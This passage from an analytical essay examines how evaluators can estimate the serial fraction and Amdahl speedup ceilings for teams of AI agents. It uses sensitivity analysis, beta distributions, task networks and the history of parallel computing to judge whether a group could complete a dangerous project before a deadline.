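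Trammell calls the missing input parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example would be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once, and another is software that coordinates a team of agents. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

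Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 agents and has the tools to use 10,000 well. If the number of agents grows tenfold each year and the capacity of the tools doubles, after two years the laboratory will have 100,000 agents but be able to use only 40,000 well. After that, progress in research that AI does without human help depends on how quickly the tools improve.

| Growth of parallelization technology | Effect on technological progress |
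|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | It accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only enough to sustain steady exponential growth | It may grow faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, as in the ten-week project. Extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. The second is coordination, as in the 14-agent crews. A million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trying every possibility at once would not get around these limits, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would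 be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far more than anyone could store.

Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and read each other's notes at once. Trammell expects the number that can work together to make a large one-time jump when AI replaces human researchers, but to remain finite.

The 2026 experiments suggest that teams of agents can quickly become better organised. Wu and colleagues shortened the critical path by 39.5% with training alone. In October, *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that were trying to write faster programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared their findings wrote faster programs than agents working separately in five of seven comparisons, but in the other two their programs were 13% and 31% slower. Agents that also had different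 roles wrote the fastest programs in all seven, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those of the separate agents.

A serial fraction measured from a team of agents goes out of date when somebody finds a better way to organise them, even if the model stays the same. An evaluator who bases a safety claim on such a measurement should repeat it after an improvement of this kind, as well as after a new model.

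Trammell thinks that how fast parallelization technology improves is important but "has barely been studied", and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measure each population's progress over a fixed period. They would look for the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and then see how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The main difficulty is that progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which happens sooner for larger teams. It would therefore help to also record how long each team takes to reach the same target.

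As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. Gao and colleagues came closest by varying team size on a small language model, but their runs included different numbers of experiments and their agents took turns. Tan and colleagues compared only one agent with four. Zhou and colleagues used only teams of four and say they have not measured scaling curves.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects

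Nobody should run a weapons project to measure the speedup from a team of AI agents, so the evidence has to come from harmless tasks. Those tasks differ from a dangerous project in several ways, and some of the differences raise the estimate of the serial fraction while others lower it.

The coding subtasks have a known list of dependencies, take minutes and involve no deliveries, and each has a test that shows immediately whether the answer is right. A weapons project has long physical waits, which raise the serial fraction f. A speedup ceiling taken from coding tasks would therefore be too high for a weapons project, and the safety claim would be too cautious. But the agents in the experiments also lose a lot of time to poor coordination, which makes the measured ceiling too low, and the two errors may not cancel.

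*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives another reason to expect coding tasks to be easy to split among agents. It models work shared between people and AI agents, assuming that agents handle routine decisions while a person makes the novel ones. The share of novel decisions is then the serial fraction, so if 10% of decisions are novel, the speedup can't exceed 10. Physical steps add delay. If this model held for dangerous projects, coding benchmarks would overstate the gain from running more copies of an agent, because the decisions in those benchmarks are mostly routine.

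The assumption fails if copies can make novel decisions themselves by trying several options at once and keeping what works. The Navier–Stokes agents solved a very novel problem, but a computer can check a mathematical result quickly. A group that has to build something to test its ideas must wait longer for an answer. The novelty model may therefore hold better for weapons projects than for AI research or intrusions, but nobody has tested it on any of the three.

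Errors also build up over long projects in ways that short tasks don't show. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps correctly in 82% of attempts, but a chain of 100 steps in only 37%. Long projects therefore need checking, which adds to the work, and to the span if later tasks have to wait for it. Extra copies can do much of the checking, so it could raise or lower f.

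AI research is the easiest of the three to imitate, because improving a small language model is a small version of the real work. The main difference is the length of the experiments. The agents' activity took almost half the time in AutoScientists when each experiment lasted five minutes, but only a tenth in the ten-week project, where the typical experiment lasted about two and a half hours. An evaluator could repeat a small study with an artificial delay before each result to see how the speedup from extra agents changes.

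The same method could test the calculation. An evaluator would choose a harmless project with a similar number of tasks, amount of waiting and average parallelism to the published network of a dangerous one, and calculate how long teams of several sizes should take. Teams of agents of those sizes would then do the project, and the evaluator would compare their times with the calculated ones. Close agreement on several harmless projects would support using the calculation on a dangerous one, but the inputs would still have to come from specialists and records of the dangerous project.

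## How errors in the serial fraction change the speedup bound

Any serial fraction that an evaluator estimates from specialists and records will contain some error. How much the error matters depends on how far it shifts the speedup and whether that shift changes whether a group could meet its deadline.

### How steeply speedup responds

For small errors, calculus gives the answer. Amdahl's formula is S = 1/D, where D = f + (1 − f)/N. If f rises by a small amount, D rises by 1 − 1/N times as much, and S falls by S² times the rise in D:

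dS/df = −(1 − 1/N) S²

An error in f changes the speedup bound roughly in proportion to the square of the speedup, so the same absolute error changes the bound far more when f is small. With a very large team, an error of 0.001 in f changes a speedup of 5 by about 0.025 and a speedup of 100 by about 10.

*The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (Los Alamos Science, 1983), published when machines with two to four fast processors were just arriving, warns that when almost all of a program can run in parallel, small changes in the parallel share cause large changes in speedup. With N processors and a serial fraction f, the speedup at f = 0 is N and the slope is −N(N − 1). For 1,024 processors, the speedup falls from 1,024 with no serial work to 91 with 1% and 24 with 4%, a curve Gustafson called "unforgivingly steep".

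Relative errors are easier to handle. The elasticity of the speedup is the percentage by which it changes when f changes by 1%:

(f/S) × dS/df = −f(1 − 1/N)S

With 1,000 copies, the elasticity of the speedup with respect to f is about −0.91 at f = 0.01 and −0.5 at f = 0.001. At f = 0.001, a 10% error in f changes the speedup by only about 5%, because the number of copies limits the team as much as the serial work does. An evaluator who expects f to be that small should put as much effort into estimating how many copies a group could run as into estimating f.

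With 10,000 copies, f dominates over a wider range.

| f | Speedup | Elasticity | Speedup if f is really half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | −1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | −1.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.05 | 20.0 | −1.00 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.99 | 196 |
| 0.001 | 909 | −0.91 | 1,667 |

Except in the last row, overstating f by a factor of two understates the speedup by almost exactly a factor of two, so it makes sense to state the uncertainty in f as a ratio. An estimate of 0.02 ± 0.01 allows ceilings from 33 to 100, even though the absolute error looks small.

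### Why an average misleads

Suppose the evaluator's uncertainty about f follows a Beta(2,18) distribution. Its mean is 2/(2 + 18), or 0.1, which would give a speedup ceiling of 10. But the mean of the ceiling, 1/f, is 19, almost twice that.

The average speedup ceiling is higher than the ceiling at the average f because a low f raises the ceiling much more than a high f lowers it. If f were equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its mean would be 0.1, which gives a ceiling of 10, but the two possible ceilings would be 50 and 5.6, which average about 28. A safety claim has to hold even when f is low. If f follows a Beta(2,18) distribution, its 5th percentile is about 0.019, so there is a 5% chance that the ceiling is above about 52.5.

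For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the mean of 1/f is (a + b − 1)/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because the distribution puts too much probability close to zero. The mean is also infinite if the evaluator treats every value of f between 0 and 0.2 as equally likely. A team of N copies can be at most N times as fast as one copy, so its average speedup is finite, but it keeps growing with N. In the 0 to 0.2 case, Amdahl's formula gives an average speedup of 27 for 1,000 copies, 38 for 10,000 and 61 for a million. These averages depend mostly on how much probability the evaluator assigned to values of f near zero, where there is the least evidence.

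The mean of f is still useful for one purpose, estimating the mean shortest duration. The shortest possible duration is f × T1, so if one copy needs 40 years and the mean of f is 0.1, the mean shortest duration is 4 years. Dividing 40 by the mean speedup bound of 19 gives 2.1 years, which is neither the mean shortest duration nor a safe minimum. The 5th percentile of f gives a shortest duration of about nine months.

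### A test against a deadline

An evaluator usually has to decide whether a group could finish in time, and can do this without settling on one value of f. Suppose that one copy would need 40 years, the group has one year, and it can run 1,000 copies. It needs a speedup of 40. Solving Amdahl's formula for f shows that the group fails if

f > (1/S − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N) = (1/40 − 1/1,000)/(1 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.024

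This is the Karp–Flatt formula with the speedup the group needs in place of a measured one. Under Beta(2,18), the probability that f is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^19 − 19x(1 − x)^18, which is about 7.5% for x = 0.024. Although the mean of f is about four times this threshold, the claim that the group cannot finish has about a 1 in 13 chance of being false.

The threshold of 0.024 is right if f counts only work that can't overlap with anything else. If f is span divided by work, a well-organised team can exceed the speedup Amdahl's formula gives, and the threshold should be 1/40, or 0.025, for any team of 40 or more. The chance of failure is then 8.1%. The difference is small for 1,000 copies, but for 100 copies Amdahl's formula would give a threshold of 0.015 and a 3.3% chance of failure, less than half the correct figure.

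These probabilities depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as Beta(2,18) has only a 1.8% chance of falling below 0.024, compared with 7.5% for the beta. Nobody is likely to have enough data to choose between the two shapes, so an evaluator should calculate both and report the higher risk. Better evidence also lowers the risk. Beta(4,36) has the same mean of 0.1 but a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.065, which reduces the chance from 7.5% to 1.4%.

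The 40-year estimate is also uncertain. If a better model could do the project alone in 20 years, the threshold would double to 0.05, and the chance that f is below it would be about 25%. Some errors in the work cancel if f and T1 come from the same network, because f × T1 is then the span, and a mistake about tasks off the critical path leaves it unchanged. These errors don't cancel automatically if T1 comes from timing a model and f comes from a network drawn for people.

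### Which tasks and links matter most

Adding one week to a critical task increases both the span and the work, which raises f by about (1 − f)/T1. Adding one week to a task with slack increases only the work, which lowers f by about f/T1. In the seven-task project, an extra week on E raises f by 0.010, and an extra week on D lowers it by 0.011.

The simplest analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their averages. This table shows the effect of varying each task between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

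| Task | Range (weeks) | Span (weeks) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–6 | 23–27 | 0.50–0.54 |
| B | 3–13 | 22–32 | 0.49–0.58 |
| C | 5–19 | 25–31 | 0.49–0.58 |
| D | 4–16 | 25–28 | 0.47–0.57 |
| E | 6–22 | 22–35 | 0.49–0.60 |
| F | 2–12 | 25–29 | 0.49–0.56 |
| G | 1–5 | 23–27 | 0.50–0.54 |

E affects the finish date most, followed by B. A and G are on the critical path in every simulated run, but they vary so little that they move the date by only two weeks either way. Planners often account for this by multiplying a task's criticality index by its standard deviation, which gives 1.95 for E, 1.22 for B, 0.67 for A and G, and 0.45 for F.

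Testing only the two ends of a range can miss the lowest f. If D takes 4 weeks, f is 0.57, and if D takes 16 weeks, f is 0.50. The minimum is 0.47, at 13 weeks, just before the chain through D becomes critical.

The evaluator can test the project's eight links in the same way, by deleting them one at a time. Deleting the link from A to B, from B to E or from E to G shortens the span to 22 weeks, and deleting any of the other five changes nothing. A link the planner forgot can matter more. If E also had to wait for C, the span would be 29 weeks and f would be 0.60.

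According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), most sensitivity analyses still vary one factor at a time. This is risky for task networks because the span is a maximum over several chains. Cutting E to its optimistic 6 weeks saves three weeks, and cutting F to its optimistic 2 weeks saves nothing. Cutting both saves six weeks, because after either cut alone, the other task's chain sets the span.

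Changing one duration at a time can miss every duration that matters. Suppose a project has two independent chains, each of which takes 10 or 20 weeks with equal probability. If the evaluator starts with both at 20 weeks, shortening only one leaves the project at 20 weeks, so neither seems to matter.

Variance-based methods avoid this by changing all the inputs together. They measure how much of the variance in the result comes from each input, using two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

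first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total-order index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

Y is the result, such as the span or f, and X is one input. The first-order index is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the evaluator learned X. The total-order index is the share that would remain, on average, if the evaluator learned every input except X.

In the two-chain project, the longer chain takes 20 weeks with probability 3/4 and 10 weeks with probability 1/4, so the variance of the project's duration is 18.75. The project takes 20 weeks if the first chain does, and 15 weeks on average if the first chain takes 10. The variance of those two averages is 6.25, so the first chain's first-order index is 6.25/18.75, or 1/3. If the evaluator knows only the second chain's duration, the remaining variance is 0 when that chain takes 20 weeks and 25 when it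 takes 10. The average is 12.5, so the first chain's total-order index is 12.5/18.75, or 2/3. Half of each chain's effect therefore depends on the other chain.

*sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for these calculations, explains that the first-order indices add up to 1 only if the inputs do not interact. Here they add up to 2/3. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that if an input's total-order index is larger than its first-order index, the input interacts with others, but the indices do not show which ones.

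*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives n(k + 2) as the number of runs a common design for this calculation needs, where k is the number of inputs and n is the size of the basic sample. With n = 10,000, the seven tasks need 90,000 runs and a network of 200 tasks needs about two million. This is feasible because each run is only a forward pass.

The same analysis can include doubtful links. If half of the experts think a link is real, the simulation includes it in half of the runs and treats its presence as another input. The evaluator may then learn that settling one disagreement between two specialists would reduce the uncertainty more than refining every duration estimate.

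Fernando Acebes Senovilla describes an Activity Risk Index for project managers that divides a project's schedule uncertainty among its tasks, in shares that add up to 100%. Managers can recalculate it as the work proceeds. But variance counts late finishes as much as early ones, and a safety claim depends only on the early ones. An evaluator can correct for this by setting Y to 1 in runs that meet the group's deadline and 0 in the rest. The indices then show which inputs most affect whether the group succeeds.

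### Errors that make a claim too strong or too cautious

Sensitivity analysis covers only what is in the network, but some of the largest errors come from how the network was drawn. The seven-task project shows the direction and rough size of these errors. The last row assumes that each handover between tasks takes half a week.

| Error | Estimated span (weeks) | Correct span (weeks) | Safety claim |
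|---|---|---|---|
| A faster route is missing | 25 | 22 | Too strong |
| B and C entered as one task | 35 | 25 | Too strong |
| A link from C to D that exists only because they share a specialist | 30 | 25 | Too strong |
| Merge bias ignored | 25 | 25.7 | Too cautious |
| Task G forgotten | 22 | 25 | Too cautious |
| Handovers ignored | 25 | 26.5 | Too cautious |

In this example, apart from the forgotten task, the errors that make the claim too strong are larger than those that make it too cautious. An invented project can't show whether that is typical, but the example is a reason not to assume that the errors will cancel.

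Real schedules give some idea of how much coarse tasks can affect an estimate of f. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) covers 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 tasks each. The share of tasks on the critical path fell roughly as the number of tasks to the power −0.79, so a schedule with ten times as many tasks had about a sixth of the share. If f fell in the same way when a planner split a project into ten times as many tasks, an estimate of 0.1 would drop to 0.016, below the threshold of 0.025.

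That is an extreme case, because the study counts tasks rather than time and compares different schedules rather than one project drawn at several levels of detail. Larger projects may have more tasks running in parallel. The study's model assumes that planners split a task into either two consecutive steps or two parallel ones, and it explains the decline by the fact that only consecutive steps can lengthen the critical path. But for the kinds of network that Vazquez and colleagues found, the model predicts a decline no steeper than the power −0.5, so something else must also contribute.

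Scheduling software can exaggerate the critical path. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example from house building in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015). Eight tasks form two overlapping paths, and the longer path takes 13 working days. When the contractor fixes the date of one inspection, the software marks all eight tasks as critical. Their durations add up to 17 days, so an evaluator who added them all would put the span at 17 days and f at 1. The correct span is 13 days, which makes f 13/17, or 0.76.

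The guide also warns about lags, which are delays written on a link instead of entered as tasks. In the same example, a two-day lag stands for paperwork. An evaluator would probably read it as a wait that copies of an AI cannot shorten, although the copies could do the paperwork. GAO also suggests checking how many of the remaining tasks are critical. If nearly all of them are, the schedule may be too serial and may reflect a shortage of staff.

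Ignoring coordination costs makes a claim too cautious, but by how much depends on the kind of cost. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of agents by an efficiency E between 0 and 1, which gives

S = 1/(f + (1 − f)/(N × E))

With f = 0.1 and 10,000 agents, even 10% efficiency lowers the speedup only from 9.99 to 9.91. This kind of inefficiency amounts to having fewer agents, and it does not change the ceiling.

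Los Alamos Science adds an overhead that grows with the number of processors, so the speedup reaches a maximum and then falls. If f is 0.1 and each copy adds overhead equal to 0.0001 of the one-copy time, the speedup peaks at about 8.4 with about 95 copies. Ten thousand copies would be slower than one, but a sensible group would run only about 95 of them. The evaluator should therefore use 8.4 as the bound. Ignoring the overhead gives 10, which is about a fifth too high.

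I think an evaluator should correct every error that makes a safety claim too strong, even with a rough guess, but correct errors that make it too cautious only when the evidence for them is good.

### When better methods lower the serial fraction

A correct estimate of f can become wrong within a few years, as happened in parallel computing in the 1980s. In 1983 Buzbee, Metropolis and Sharp doubted that scientists could find enough simultaneous tasks to keep even 64 processors working at high performance. In 1986 Alan Karp, who later helped devise the Karp–Flatt formula, offered $100 to anyone whose practical program ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) points out that a limit of 200 assumes at least 0.5% of any practical program is serial.

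By March 1988 a team at Sandia had beaten the limit by running three programs more than 500 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one, with the problem size held fixed. By the Karp–Flatt formula, their serial fractions were at most about 0.1%, a fifth of what the challenge assumed. The serial fractions Gustafson published for the three programs are several times larger, so they cannot apply to these runs.

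Much of the gain came from reorganising steps that had looked serial. Loading a program onto 1,024 processors one after another takes over a thousand steps. The Sandia team had the first processor pass the program to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, so that every processor had it after ten relays. In one program, overlapping the messages cut the time spent on them to about a third. Denning did not expect such results for every problem. In some image processing, the amount of work in the later steps depends on what is in the picture, which leaves many processors idle.

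AI teams are at a similar stage, and Trammell expects the tools for working in parallel to keep improving. Better training shortened the span by 39.5% for Wu and colleagues' agents. If it did the same for the 40-year project without changing the total work, the chance that a group could finish within a year would rise from 8.1% to about 18%.

An evaluator can use this to set an expiry date for a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods lower f by 30% a year. An f of 0.1 would then reach the threshold of 0.025 in just under four years. If the time one copy needs also fell by 30% a year, the claim would expire in just under two years.

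Physical waits don't shrink this way. If 18 months of the four-year span are deliveries and processes that no method can speed up, the project takes at least 18 months, so the one-year claim holds however well the copies organise themselves. A claim based on physical waits will therefore stay true for longer than one based on the difficulty of dividing up mental work.

### Whether the bounds are too loose to use

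A sceptic could object that bounds this uncertain are useless for planning a project. The middle 90% of Beta(2,18) puts the serial fraction between 0.019 and 0.226, which gives a speedup ceiling between 4.4 and 52.5 and a shortest duration between nine months and nine years. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes its formulas for when extra agents stop paying off as "order-of-magnitude guides".

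But the evaluator only has to know whether the project would finish by a deadline. The table applies the same loose distribution to the 40-year project with different deadlines, assuming the group has more copies than it can use.

| Deadline | Threshold for f | Chance that the group could finish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 6 months | 0.0125 | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 0.025 | 8.1% |
| 2 years | 0.05 | 25% |
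| 4 years | 0.1 | 58% |

Whether the objection holds depends on the deadline. The loose estimate supports a fairly confident claim for a deadline of three months, but it rules nothing out for a deadline of two years or more. In that case, the evaluator needs a better estimate or a different argument.

The reply has a weakness, because a threshold test depends on the low tail of the distribution, where the choice between a beta and a lognormal curve changed the answer by a factor of four. One way around this is to leave out the probabilities and report how wrong the estimate would have to be for the claim to fail. At f = 0.1 with a one-year deadline, the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of four. The evaluator can then compare that margin with the errors found in other projects.

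Brown and colleagues' weapons network has a span of 260 weeks, which is 1.67 times a three-year deadline. Letting the state skip some steps cut the span to 208 weeks, which removes half the margin. If dividing the tasks more finely then halved the span, as reorganising the agents did on the hardest questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the project would take 104 weeks and the claim that it can't meet the deadline would fail. With a one-year deadline, the project would still take twice as long as the group has, even after both corrections.
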